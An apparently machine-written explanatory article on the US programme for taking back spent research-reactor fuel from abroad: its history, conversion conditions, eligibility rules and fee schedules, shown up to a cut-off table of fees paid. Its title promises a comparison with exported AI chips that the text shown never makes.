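# The US Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program, and what it shows about taking back exported AI chips

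## Why did the United States agree to take back fuel it had sold?

The Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program (the acceptance programme) is a US government scheme for bringing back used nuclear fuel from research reactors in other countries. It covers US-origin fuel, which is fuel containing uranium enriched in the United States, whichever country made the fuel. The US Department of Energy (DOE) began the programme on 13 May 1996 and opened it to reactor operators in 41 countries. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a body within DOE, has run it since 2004. According to DOE's launch press release, *Clinton Administration Reduces Trade in Bomb-Grade Nuclear Materials* (1996), the eligible fuel came to about 20 tonnes and contained about 5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb.

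The United States had sold much of that uranium, and its agreements with the buyers did not oblige them to send the used fuel back. DOE took it anyway, at some expense, because foreign operators had agreed to give up bomb-grade uranium only if they could return their fuel. By 1993 some of them had begun to act as though that arrangement no longer held.

### Bomb-grade fuel in small reactors

A research reactor is a small reactor that supplies neutrons for science, training, materials testing or medical isotopes, and no electricity. The foreign reactors listed in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) range from units of a few kilowatts to Canada's 125-megawatt NRU. (GAO, the General Accounting Office until 2004 and the Government Accountability Office since, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

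Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Commercial power reactors typically need 3% to 5%. The uranium that the United States exported for research reactors typically contained 93%, according to GAO's 1984 review, *Return of Spent Nuclear Fuel from Foreign Research Reactors*. Fuel that rich allows a very compact core with the intense neutron flux that experimenters want, but it can also be used in a bomb. By convention, uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 is highly enriched uranium (HEU), usable in nuclear weapons. Uranium below 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU), which DOE described in 1996 as not directly usable in them.

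That 20% line is disputed. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the enrichment level below which a weapon becomes impractical is somewhere under 20%. They were concerned about high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which they define as uranium with between 10% and 20% uranium-235, and which many new reactor designs need. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing and thought it neglected how a lower ceiling of 10% or 12% would harm nuclear technology. In January 2025, NNSA was finalising plans to commission a National Academies study of the risk, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). (IPFM is the International Panel on Fissile Materials, whose co-founder Frank von Hippel is one of Kemp's co-authors.) Research reactors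 that give up HEU mostly switch to fuel just under 20%, so if Kemp and colleagues are right, the switch makes a bomb harder to build but still possible.

The fuel remains dangerous after use, because the reactor burns only part of the uranium-235 and a chemical plant can extract the rest. Spent fuel is highly radioactive when it leaves the reactor, which offers some protection against theft. The protection is weaker than for power station fuel, because research reactor fuel holds fewer of the most radioactive fission products. Fresh fuel in storage has no such protection, and a thief could carry it by hand. The Department of Energy raised this concern in its *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1996), which formally created the acceptance programme. NNSA figures in *History of the U.S. Origin Program and its Current End State* (Galan and Jackson, 2019) work out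 at roughly 22 kilograms of weapons-usable material per weapon. For comparison, BR2, a large reactor in Belgium, burned 27 kilograms of uranium-235 a year.

### Leases, then sales

The United States had supplied all this material itself. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, from the 1950s on, it provided reactor technology and enriched uranium to countries that promised in return not to develop nuclear weapons. Galan and Jackson, who work in the NNSA office that brings the fuel back, say the United States also supplied uranium so that countries would not need to build their own enrichment plants. By mid-1984, according to DOE records, the United States had signed cooperation agreements with 43 countries and exported about 16,700 kilograms of HEU.

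Until 1964 the United States leased the uranium, and the leases provided for the return of the spent fuel. After 1964 it mostly sold the uranium outright, but DOE continued to accept the spent fuel under what became known as the Off-Site Fuels Policy. Galan and Jackson date the start of returns to 1958, while GAO, in its 1994 report, dates it to 1968, perhaps because one date marks the first acceptance of fuel and the other the start of the formal policy.

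The sales agreements let buyers choose whether to return fuel. An owner who wanted to send fuel back signed a contract with DOE, paid for transport, reprocessing and disposal, and received a credit for the recovered uranium against its next purchase of HEU. DOE officials told GAO in 1984 that countries used the service because they lacked storage or could not find cheaper reprocessing elsewhere. Many evidently did without it, since only about 1,500 kilograms of HEU had come back by the end of 1983, half of it from France and Canada. That was about 9% of the HEU exported, although reactors had burned some of the rest and were still using some.

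DOE had a minor use for the returned fuel. Its plants at Savannah River in South Carolina and in Idaho dissolved the fuel and separated the uranium. Another plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, turned the uranium into metal for the Savannah River reactors that made plutonium and tritium for the US weapons programme. Foreign fuel supplied less than 1% of what those reactors consumed, but the separation plants were running anyway, and a little extra fuel added almost nothing to their costs. DOE charged $1,000 a kilogram. Taking fuel back cost little as long as the weapons complex was busy, which partly explains why nobody in Washington had to think hard about the policy until the late 1980s.

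### The bargain over conversion

In 1978 DOE started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme (RERTR) because Congress and the public were increasingly worried that somebody would divert HEU into weapons. The programme's aim was conversion, which means changing a reactor to run on LEU fuel. Conversion is difficult because uranium enriched to just under 20% holds little more than a fifth as much uranium-235 as the same weight at 93%, so a fuel designer has to fit several times more uranium into the same space. DOE paid for the development of new high-density fuels that would make this possible.

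Even with the new fuels, operators had little to gain from converting their reactors to LEU. They told GAO that they could run fewer tests on it, that their fuel costs would rise, and that some of them would have trouble with their licences. According to the Department of Energy (DOE), operators made it clear from the start of RERTR that they would convert only if DOE kept taking their spent fuel. DOE accepted this condition, and in 1986 it extended the Off-Site Fuels Policy to spent LEU fuel. Without that change, operators who converted could not have returned their LEU fuel under the policy.

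The policy rested on a series of notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, and it carried expiry dates. Galan and Jackson write that it was also included in bilateral agreements. Operators thought DOE had obligations to them, and BR2's managers wrote to the Energy Secretary in October 1992 that DOE might be reneging. But DOE seems to have treated the policy in those years as discretionary and under review.

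The arrangement led some foreign operators to convert their reactors. By January 1994, 12 of the 41 larger foreign research reactors in operation (those of 1 megawatt or more) had converted fully and three had converted in part. Of the other 26, 12 were taking steps that could lead to conversion. The United States had converted a smaller share of its own reactors. Only five of the 35 US university reactors that leased HEU from DOE had converted, and all four of the research reactors that DOE itself operated still ran on HEU. DOE officials conceded to GAO that this was unfair to the foreign operators who had converted first.

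### What happened when returns stopped

The Off-Site Fuels Policy expired on 31 December 1988 for HEU fuel and on 31 December 1992 for LEU fuel. DOE had concluded that it could not renew the policy without environmental studies. In February 1991 it published a short assessment that proposed a finding of no significant impact, but environmental groups objected, and members of the public demanded a full environmental impact statement before any long-term policy. According to a DOE official, the department then did nothing further until April 1992, when it announced that it would phase out reprocessing and began an internal review. The phase-out would remove a cheap way to handle returned foreign fuel, which DOE would then have to store as waste.

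Research reactors have small storage pools. When a pool fills up, the operator has to shut the reactor down, build more storage or send fuel away. BR2 reached that point first. In September 1993 its director general wrote to DOE that the Belgian licensing authorities would force a shutdown unless 144 spent fuel elements left the pool by the end of the year. He was negotiating to have them reprocessed at Dounreay in Scotland, but would reconsider if DOE guaranteed by 1 October that it would take them.

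DOE did not reply. Its officials later told GAO that they had been busy drafting an environmental assessment. BR2's operator signed with AEA Technology, the British government body that ran the Dounreay plant. On 26 October the Energy Secretary approved emergency measures to accept the fuel, and DOE offered a price below its own costs and up to $600,000 towards breaking the contract. BR2's operator kept the British contract, which DOE officials blamed on political pressure from the British.

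A German operator sent 132 elements to Dounreay that same autumn. German law does not allow a reactor to run without a firm plan for its spent fuel, and operators there had long satisfied the authorities by pointing to DOE's habit of taking it back, but this no longer worked. GAO's account of the shipment does not name the reactor, but it may have been FRG-1, which had asked DOE to take the same number of elements and had finished converting to LEU in 1991. If so, its operator had kept its side of the bargain. In October 1993 the German operator offered to sell DOE the 16 kilograms of HEU that Dounreay would extract from the fuel. DOE at first declined, for lack of money.

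Those 16 kilograms are a good example of what worried the State Department. Reprocessing turned spent fuel that was hard to steal into separated HEU, which its owner could sell or have made into new HEU fuel. The United States could not forbid this reprocessing because its agreement with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, let member countries reprocess US-origin fuel within the Community without American consent.

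Reprocessing also discouraged operators from converting to LEU, because Dounreay took only HEU fuel. The standard LEU replacement was a uranium-silicide fuel that the Department of Energy had developed in the 1980s, and no plant anywhere offered to process it. The department's *Supplement Analysis for the Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program* (2004) describes the history. Savannah River had shown by 1983 that it could handle silicide fuel, but it suspended processing in the early 1990s. Dounreay processed the fuel in laboratory trials but found the equipment for larger campaigns uneconomical. The French plant at La Hague did not take the fuel at the time. An operator who wanted to rely on reprocessing therefore had to stay with HEU or go back to it.

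Several operators told DOE that they would cancel or delay conversion, and they had other possible suppliers of HEU in Europe and perhaps in Russia. But they also had a strong incentive to say this, and in March 1994 GAO described two operators that had turned to reprocessing and none that had reverted to HEU fuel. Operators seem to have overstated their storage problems too. The operators of eleven reactors asked DOE to take 970 elements before 1996. After US officials visited the reactors, DOE decided that taking 359 elements from nine of them would be enough to prevent a shutdown or a shipment to Dounreay. There is good evidence that some pools were full and that some operators turned to reprocessing, but the wider collapse of RERTR was a plausible forecast.

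### From urgent relief to a new policy

On 13 July 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that DOE would take foreign fuel again. The State Department had pressed for this, according to *Government perspective*, an article in NUEXCO's trade monthly, and European operators were already complaining that DOE insisted on LEU as a condition. O'Leary ordered a quick assessment for the reactors in the most trouble and a full environmental impact statement for everything else.

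The Department of Energy (DOE) reduced the amount of fuel covered by its "urgent-relief" acceptance before approving it. The October 1993 draft covered up to 700 elements, and the February 1994 draft covered 448. DOE's *Finding of No Significant Impact* (April 1994) approved the return of up to 409 highly enriched uranium (HEU) elements from eight reactors in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. Six of the eight reactors either had no right to reprocess their fuel or could not get permission in time, so their alternative was to shut down. DOE considered helping them build more storage in Europe but rejected the idea because nobody could build and license it soon enough.

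The United States also wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended indefinitely, which its parties were to decide on in 1995. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons are supposed to share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, and the Department of Energy feared that a series of forced reactor shutdowns would give them a grievance just before the vote. Two shipments went ahead under the finding, although South Carolina fought them in court.

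DOE did not finish the full statement until February 1996. About 900 people attended its 17 public hearings on the draft, and it received some 5,000 written comments. The statement compared the following options.

| Option | What it involved | Radiation impact in the United States | DOE's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | No shipments and no help abroad | None directly | Inconsistent with nonproliferation policy |
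| Storage overseas | US help with storage sites abroad | None directly | Inconsistent with nonproliferation policy |
| Reprocessing overseas | British or French plants extract the HEU and dilute it to LEU; the United States takes the waste that home countries cannot | Very small | No incentive to use LEU, and no US control over operators or plants |
| Combination | Some fuel reprocessed abroad, some managed in the United States | Higher, still extremely low | Same objections to the reprocessing part |
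| Acceptance | Fuel goes to South Carolina and Idaho | Higher, still extremely low | Chosen |

Federal rules required the Department of Energy (DOE) to say which option was best for the environment. It named managing the fuel overseas, second only to doing nothing, but chose to accept the fuel. The ranking counted effects inside the United States, so any plan that left the fuel elsewhere was bound to do well. The differences between the options were also tiny. DOE judged every option to be well within legal limits and concluded that environmental impact gave it no basis for choosing. The fuel it would accept amounted to less than 1% of the 2,700 tonnes of spent fuel it already managed.

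The remaining reason was nonproliferation, and on that ground DOE had a strong case against reprocessing. Operators who relied on reprocessing would have had to keep using HEU. Diluting the recovered uranium would have helped, but the United States could not force anyone to do it. The two countries with reprocessing plants also insisted on returning the waste to the countries that had shipped them the fuel, many of which had nowhere to put it.

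The case against overseas storage is weaker. DOE rejected it in a single sentence as inconsistent with policy, even though storing the fuel under guard abroad would also have kept it out of the reprocessing plants. DOE had objected in 1994 that there was no time to build storage, but that objection is weaker against a policy meant to run for years. DOE probably chose acceptance because it offered more control. DOE would run every stage itself or govern it through contracts with the operators, and it could use those contracts to require them to convert their reactors in return.

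Many people who commented on the draft asked why American sites should store fuel for rich allies that could look after their own. DOE replied that the program's purpose depended mostly on including those allies. Taking fuel only from poorer countries would have strongly encouraged the rich ones to return to HEU, and would have opened the United States to accusations of breaking its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. DOE also declined to take only HEU fuel, because that would have punished operators who had already converted to low-enriched uranium.

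The Department of Energy limited the program to fuel discharged over ten years. Its stated purpose was to recover as much US-origin HEU as possible from international commerce, while giving operators and their governments time to convert their reactors to LEU fuel and make their own arrangements for the LEU fuel they discharged afterwards. It rejected an open-ended commitment for HEU fuel because other countries would then have little reason to arrange their own disposal. It also considered five years, but thought that was too short for operators to find an alternative, so some might refuse to convert.

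## Which fuel could be returned, and what did the operator have to promise?

The Department of Energy set the programme's limits in the May 1996 decision that created it (61 Federal Register 25092). It would take fuel from 41 countries, up to 19.2 tonnes of heavy metal in about 22,700 fuel elements. Heavy metal mass is the weight of the uranium alone, without the aluminium or steel around it. The department would also take up to 0.6 tonnes of material left over from making isotopes.

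Even in the 41 eligible countries, an operator whose reactor ran on HEU and could run on LEU had to sign an agreement to convert it. DOE would take nothing from an operator who refused.

### Two kinds of fuel

DOE accepted only aluminium-based fuel and TRIGA fuel. Aluminium-based fuel has aluminium cladding around either a uranium alloy or a uranium compound mixed with aluminium. TRIGA fuel is a mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride, usually clad in stainless steel. The fuel is named after the TRIGA reactors, a family of small pool reactors that General Atomics built for training, research and isotope production.

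In 1996 the Department of Energy (DOE) forecast that it would receive 17,803 aluminium-based elements containing 18.2 tonnes of uranium, and 4,940 TRIGA elements containing 1 tonne. Country tables that DOE reprinted in 2004 put nearly three-fifths of the uranium in Canada, France and Japan.

DOE based the forecast on a survey of reactors and on international records. Many of the reactors were still running, so it had to estimate how much fuel each would discharge over the next ten years. It therefore treated the overall total as a limit and the country figures as estimates, according to its *Supplement Analysis of Acceptance of Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1998). The 1996 decision also listed countries rather than individual reactors, which helped when 12 HEU assemblies were found in late 1997 at ESSOR, a closed reactor at Ispra in Italy that DOE had not counted. DOE concluded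 that it could accept such fuel without a new environmental study as long as the programme stayed within its overall total.

### The eligibility rules

What DOE would take depended mainly on the state of the reactor on 13 May 1996, when the policy took effect.

| Reactor on 13 May 1996 | Fuel DOE would accept | What the operator had to promise |
|---|---|---|
| Running on LEU, or converting to it | HEU and LEU | To finish converting, if it still used HEU |
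| Running on HEU and able to convert | HEU and LEU | To convert, with milestones and a schedule |
| Running on HEU and due to close during the policy period | HEU | To close by a specific date |
| Running on HEU with a lifetime core, or with no suitable LEU fuel | HEU | No conversion |
| Already closed | HEU and LEU | Nothing |
| Not yet operating | None | Not eligible |

DOE's main aim was to end the use of HEU in civilian reactors, so operators who could convert to LEU but had not yet done so had to promise to convert. DOE took all the fuel from operators who already used LEU, including any HEU left over from before conversion.

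DOE made exceptions where a promise to convert would have achieved little. A lifetime core is a single load of fuel meant to last as long as the reactor does, so converting means discarding fuel that still works. Converting a reactor that is about to close wastes money, and an operator with no suitable LEU fuel cannot convert at all. DOE did not state these reasons, but refusing the fuel in such cases would only have left more HEU abroad. The exception for closures was generous, since an operator could name a closing date in 2005, run on HEU until then and still return the fuel. DOE required no promise from the owners of reactors that had already closed, because there was nothing left to convert.

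DOE treated unused fuel from eligible reactors as if it were spent. A policy limited to spent fuel would have left out unused HEU, which is the easiest to steal. Converted reactors were also likely to have unused HEU left over.

An operator with both kinds of fuel had to send all its HEU before DOE would take any LEU. Without this rule, an operator could have cleared the LEU from its storage pool and kept the HEU. DOE allowed exceptions in special circumstances, for example if an LEU element was deteriorating and a delay would cause a health or safety problem.

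DOE also refused fuel from any reactor that started up after the policy took effect. It gave no specific reason in the decision, but it wanted new reactors to use LEU from the start and did not want to accept foreign fuel indefinitely. The operator of a new reactor could plan for disposal before building it.

### The promise to convert

The Department of Energy (DOE) ran the programme through contracts with individual operators, according to its *Office of Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policy; Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (1996), so the operator, not its government, promised to convert. DOE required a separate agreement setting out the milestones and schedule for conversion. It named no penalty for missing them in its 1996 decision, though it could presumably refuse later shipments. Refusal would have worried an operator with little storage space more than one with plenty.

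Isotope producers had to make a similar promise. They make isotopes such as molybdenum-99, which hospitals use in medical scans, by placing pieces of uranium called targets in a reactor and extracting the isotope chemically. DOE would take the remaining uranium only if the reactor operator formally committed to switch to LEU targets when they became available. Such targets were still under development in 1996. GAO reported in November 2004 that an Indonesian reactor had agreed to stop using HEU for isotope production by 2006, but had not finalised plans to return the material.

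DOE may sometimes have asked for more than a promise to convert. GAO described a partly converted Turkish reactor that had to finish converting before it could return its HEU, but the operator didn't have the LEU fuel to do so. Under the published rules, an agreement to convert should have been enough. But GAO may have meant only that the reactor still needed its HEU to run.

### Why DOE accepted LEU

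Most of the uranium in the programme was LEU: about 15,000 kilograms, compared with 5,000 kilograms of HEU, according to GAO. Seven of the 41 countries had received no American HEU. DOE was offering to store a large amount of material that it did not consider directly usable in weapons.

The program accepted LEU fuel as well as HEU. No foreign plant would reprocess the standard LEU fuel, so accepting only HEU would have penalised operators for converting to LEU. For the same reason, DOE generally charged less for LEU.

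DOE's parallel programme for returning Russian-origin fuel to Russia covers HEU in 14 countries, and operators must agree to convert or close their reactors. Unlike the American programme, it excludes LEU, because DOE does not see LEU as a proliferation risk. This suggests that DOE accepted American LEU in exchange for reactor conversions, not because it was worried about the material.

In 2004, the Russian programme was still weak evidence that DOE did not need to accept spent LEU. When GAO compared the two programmes that year, the Russian one had moved only about 100 kilograms of HEU, all of it unused fuel. It was not yet clear whether operators would convert and stay converted if nobody would take their spent LEU.

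### How the rules applied to three operators

Suppose an operator in 1996 has an HEU reactor, 200 spent HEU elements in its pool and ten unused ones in a store. The operator signs an agreement to convert the reactor to LEU fuel by 2000. DOE can take the 200 spent elements straight away, along with any unused ones the reactor no longer needs. After conversion, the reactor discharges LEU fuel, which DOE also takes once all the HEU has gone. If an LEU element starts to corrode before then, DOE can take it early.

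A neighbouring operator has the same reactor and fuel, but refuses to convert because its experiments would suffer. DOE takes none of its fuel, including the ten unused elements. The operator can become eligible later by agreeing to convert or by setting a closing date. Until then, its HEU stays at the site DOE most wants to remove it from. DOE was relying on full storage pools to change such operators' minds, so one with spare storage or a reprocessing contract could hold out.

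DOE would refuse fuel from an operator that opened an LEU reactor in 1999, even though the operator had never used HEU and its fuel might be identical to the LEU that DOE accepted from converted reactors.

Australia faced this problem. Its HIFAR reactor had run since 1958 and was due to close in 2006, and its replacement was due to start in 2005. The new reactor was meant to use a new type of LEU fuel that plants outside the United States could process, but that fuel was late, so the reactor would have to use an existing LEU fuel until about 2012. In the Federal Register notice of December 2004, DOE reasoned that replacing an HEU reactor with an LEU one was in effect a conversion, and it agreed to take about 96 elements from the new reactor. The exception was sensible because the original rule penalised an operator for giving up HEU by building a new reactor instead of refitting the old one.

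### The HEU left out

DOE amended its 1996 decision several times, mostly without changing which fuel was eligible. The first amendment, the *Revision to the Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1996), came ten weeks after the decision and changed only the point at which the United States took ownership of the fuel. For countries outside the high-income group, DOE could now take ownership before the fuel reached an American port. Chile, Brazil and Colombia had asked who would be liable if one country's fuel caused damage in another's territory during a shared voyage.

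DOE was slower to deal with the HEU that it had excluded in 1996. An internal audit, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recovery of Highly Enriched Uranium Provided to Foreign Countries* (2004), drew attention to it that February. The auditors put the American HEU held by 51 countries in 1993 at more than 17,500 kilograms, of which about 5,200 kilograms, or 30%, was eligible for the programme, according to Government Executive's *Energy Department restructures efforts to recover foreign uranium* (2004). According to GAO, they found that the programme did not cover the other 12,300 kilograms because DOE had limited the types of fuel it would accept.

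The figure of 12,300 kilograms may overstate how much HEU was left to recover. The total of 17,500 kilograms is close to all the HEU the United States had exported by mid-1984, about 16,700 kilograms. Reactors had burned some of that, and operators had returned some before 1993, so the auditors may have counted the amount exported rather than the amount remaining in 1993. Even so, DOE had excluded a large amount of HEU from a programme meant to recover as much as possible.

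The auditors recommended that DOE consider covering all the HEU the United States had exported. DOE officials told GAO that they planned to deal with the excluded HEU through a separate programme. Adding it to the existing programme would require a new environmental analysis, and they did not want that to delay extending the programme's deadline. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, wanted a task force to visit the most dangerous sites and remove the HEU as quickly as possible. Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to create one, with $40 million for its first year.

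### The gap material decision of 2009

In January 2009 DOE extended the programme to some of the excluded fuel, which it called "gap material". Under the Department of Energy's *Revised Record of Decision for the Environmental Impact Statement* (2009), it could accept spent research reactor fuel containing up to 1 tonne of heavy metal. The fuel had to contain HEU that came from another country, or US-origin HEU that DOE had not considered in 1996. It also had to meet four conditions:

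- It posed a threat to US national security.
- Someone could use it in an improvised nuclear device.
- It presented a high risk of terrorism.
- There was no other reasonable way to protect it from theft or diversion.

The spent fuel would go to Savannah River if it met the site's technical requirements and the site had room. DOE also agreed to take some unused HEU fuel of foreign origin, which would go to the Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge.

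DOE left the overall limit at 19.2 tonnes, well above the roughly 6.9 tonnes it now expected to recover under the existing rules, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Supplement Analysis for the U.S. Disposition of Gap Material-Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2009). NNSA had so far identified about 0.35 tonnes of gap material in 13 countries. Canada accounted for 41 of the 77 expected shipping casks, and South Africa for 18. Ghana, Nigeria and Syria were new to the programme. Iran and Pakistan were also among the 13, though American diplomats had already tried without success to get both to return their US-origin HEU.

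The four conditions concerned how dangerous the fuel was. None required an operator to convert, although DOE said the programme's existing conditions would still apply. Even if the whole tonne newly allowed had been US-origin HEU, it would have equalled only about 8% of the 12,300 kilograms that the auditors had identified as left out of the programme.

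## Who paid, and how much?

Operators in high-income countries paid DOE a fee for every kilogram of fuel they returned, and paid to prepare and ship it. DOE covered the costs for operators in other countries. By the end of fiscal year 2004, the fees totalled $97.3 million, about 84% of what DOE had spent on the programme. That spending did not include permanent disposal of the fuel.

DOE used the World Bank's income groups to decide who paid. In 1996 the high-income group included 17 of the programme's 41 participants: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The other 24 ranged from Bangladesh and Zaire to Greece, Portugal and South Korea.

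The Department of Energy's *Establishment of the Fee Policy for Acceptance of Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1996), published two weeks after the programme began, sets out the terms. Operators in high-income countries paid for inspection, paperwork and, where necessary, sealing the fuel in cans. They also paid for transport to DOE's site in South Carolina or Idaho, and the fee was due when DOE accepted the fuel there. Operators in the other 24 countries were to pay for none of this. GAO wrote in 2004 that DOE paid "most" of their transport costs, so a few may have contributed something.

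The Department of Energy's (DOE's) choice of ports made shipping more expensive. DOE brought the fuel in through naval weapons stations because they offered better security, but commercial ships do not make scheduled stops at military ports. Much of the fuel therefore had to come on chartered ships, and DOE decided that operators in high-income countries would pay the extra cost of their own shipments. It tried to limit that cost by putting up to eight shipping casks on each ship.

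The Department of Energy (1999) revised its fee policy to deal with countries that changed income group during the programme, which was due to run for 13 years. The fee still depended partly on the income group of the country that shipped the fuel. By 2004 DOE officials counted Greece, Portugal and South Korea as high-income countries. All three had returned fuel by then, but GAO's list of payments includes no fees from any of them, perhaps because they shipped it before they changed group.

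Under the two-tier rule, an operator in a country just below the threshold paid nothing, while one in a country just above it could owe several million dollars for the same fuel. Any operator that expected its country to move above the threshold therefore had a good reason to ship early.

### Why DOE did not charge everyone the full cost

In the early 1980s, DOE had to charge the full cost of processing foreign fuel, according to GAO's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982). It charged at least $30,000 for each return, plus an amount per kilogram for managing the waste. The minimum covered starting up the process, recovering the uranium and cleaning out the plant, which cost much the same for a small batch as for a large one.

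A Savannah River official estimated that a country needed to send about 100 kilograms at once to make a return worthwhile. Countries with less tended to store their fuel until they had enough, so HEU accumulated abroad.

The HEU that had come back by then contained about 1,100 kilograms of uranium-235, or 7% of the amount exported. Argonne National Laboratory, the DOE laboratory that assessed how much fuel foreign reactors needed, pointed out that most of the exports could never have come back. Reactors burned nearly half of the uranium and processing lost nearly a fifth, so at most about 4,800 kilograms could have returned. The United States had recovered 23% of that amount.

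American officials disagreed about the reason. One official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency favored abolishing the minimum charge or varying it by country. Argonne thought shipping was probably the bigger deterrent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed the exports, knew of at least one country that had hesitated because it could get neither money nor new uranium in exchange for what DOE recovered.

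GAO warned that the minimum charge and high shipping costs might be discouraging some countries, and it recommended that DOE find out the main reasons so little fuel was being returned. GAO's evidence was thin, consisting largely of American officials' opinions. DOE replied that it could not cut its charges because it had to recover its costs, but that it would encourage small users to combine their fuel into single batches. The minimum then rose, reaching $44,500 a batch by 1986, according to the Department of Energy's *Receipt and Financial Settlement Provisions for Nuclear Research Reactor Fuels* (1986), although operators could still share a batch to avoid paying the full amount.

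When DOE designed the acceptance programme, it considered three other ways of dividing the bill:

- The United States could subsidise every country.
- It could charge every country the full cost.
- It could charge high-income countries the full cost and subsidise the rest.

DOE thought charging every operator the full cost would exclude some in rich countries and many or all elsewhere. Their HEU would then stay abroad. Subsidizing every operator would make American taxpayers cover costs that some operators could afford themselves.

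DOE's policy removed the charge for the 24 poorer countries and paid for their shipping, which dealt with both obstacles GAO had described in 1982. From rich countries, DOE wanted to recover as much as it could without pushing anyone towards reprocessing. It therefore set their fee to compete with the estimated cost of reprocessing, as GAO later reported, and accepted that the fee would not cover all of DOE's costs.

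The new fee was still much higher than the old one. The maximum for aluminium-based HEU fuel was $4,500 a kilogram, compared with a basic rate of $1,000 in 1986. For silicide LEU fuel, it was $3,750, compared with $835. The old charges were meant to cover the full cost of processing, but the new fees covered only part of DOE's costs, which now also included decades of storage and eventual burial.

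DOE was not entirely clear about how much of this the fees would pay for. It wrote in its 1996 notice that they would go towards all aspects of receiving and managing the fuel, "including geologic disposal". GAO reported in 2004 that DOE had never intended the fees to cover the long-term cost of permanent disposal. Both can be true if DOE expected the fees to pay for only part of the disposal.

### The fee per kilogram

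DOE charged by total mass, so operators paid for the weight of the cladding, structural parts, the aluminium mixed with the uranium and any canning. The published rates were ceilings, and DOE set the actual fee in its contract with each operator. It published no rate for material left over from isotope production, and said in 2012 that it would agree those fees case by case.

The ceilings stayed the same for almost 16 years. In January 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Revised Fee Policy for Acceptance of Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2012) raised them in three steps because the cost of managing spent fuel had "risen dramatically". The steps were meant to soften the effect of the increase and give countries time to find the money.

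| In force from | Aluminium-based LEU | Aluminium-based HEU | TRIGA LEU | TRIGA HEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | $3,750 | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| 31 January 2012 | $5,625 | $4,500 | $5,625 | $4,500 |
| 1 January 2014 | $7,500 | $6,750 | $7,500 | $6,750 |
| 1 January 2016 | $7,500 | $9,000 | $7,500 | $9,000 |

NNSA described this as a 100% increase. The rates for aluminium-based fuel and for TRIGA fuel containing HEU did double, but the rate for TRIGA fuel containing LEU rose by only two-thirds.

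The order in which DOE changed its fees made LEU more expensive to return than HEU for four years. In 1996, DOE charged 20% more for aluminium-based HEU fuel than for LEU. From January 2012, LEU cost 25% more than HEU, and in 2014 and 2015 it cost 11% more. In 2016, HEU again cost 20% more than LEU.

The change also affected operators who already had contracts. In 1996 DOE had reserved the right to change the fee for fuel not yet under a signed contract, which implied that a contract fixed the price. In 2012 NNSA said it intended to negotiate an "equitable adjustment" to existing contracts in line with the new rates. It also kept the right to adjust an individual operator's fee in "unique and compelling circumstances".

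### What one shipment would cost

Suppose a high-income operator has aluminium-based fuel with a total mass of 600 kilograms, and DOE charges the maximum rate. The fee is the total mass times the rate in force, so for an HEU shipment in 1996 it is 600 × $4,500, or $2.70 million. The next table shows the fee at each date. NNSA introduced a minimum fee of $200,000 per shipment in 2012, so the table also shows the mass below which the operator would have paid that minimum instead.

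| In force from | Fee for 600 kg of LEU fuel | Fee for 600 kg of HEU fuel | Minimum applies to LEU below | Minimum applies to HEU below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | $2.25 million | $2.70 million | No minimum | No minimum |
| 31 January 2012 | $3.375 million | $2.70 million | 35.6 kg | 44.4 kg |
| 1 January 2014 | $4.50 million | $4.05 million | 26.7 kg | 29.6 kg |
| 1 January 2016 | $4.50 million | $5.40 million | 26.7 kg | 22.2 kg |

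The price depended heavily on when an operator shipped. An LEU operator who shipped in February 2012 paid $1.125 million more than one who shipped in December 2011. An HEU operator had until the end of 2013 to ship at the 1996 price, and each of the two later increases added $1.35 million. These amounts exclude the costs of preparation and transport.

The minimum made no difference to a shipment of this size, but it raised the price of a small one. At the 2014 rate, 10 kilograms of LEU fuel would have cost $75,000 by weight, but with the minimum the operator paid $200,000, or $20,000 a kilogram. An operator with a few HEU elements left over after conversion was in a similar position, and DOE particularly wanted to collect this material.

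NNSA said the minimum reflected the cost of providing the service at all, the same reason DOE had given GAO thirty years earlier. In 1982, the minimum probably led small holders to store their fuel and wait. The new minimum was less of an obstacle in one respect, because it did not apply to poorer countries, whose costs DOE still paid. However, NNSA did not say in the notice whether operators who shared a ship could also share the minimum.

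### What DOE collected

By the end of fiscal year 2004, operators in 13 of the 17 high-income participating countries had paid fees. The other four (Belgium, Finland, France and Israel) had returned no fuel. GAO published each country's payments in 2004 dollars and the weight of uranium it had sent back. The last column below divides the payments by the weight.

| Country | Fees paid | Uranium returned | Fee per kg of uranium |
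|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $36.9 million | 835 kg | $44,000 |
| Germany | $21.9 million | 403 kg | $54,000 |
| Sweden | $12.4 million | 343 kg | $36,000 |
| Denmark | $5.7 million | 315 kg | $18,000 |
| Italy | $5.3 million | 70 kg | $76,000 |
| Switzerland | $3.4 million | 107 kg | $32,000 |
| Netherlands | $2.6 million | 21 kg | $124,000 |
| Australia | $2.2 million | 34 kg | $65,000 |
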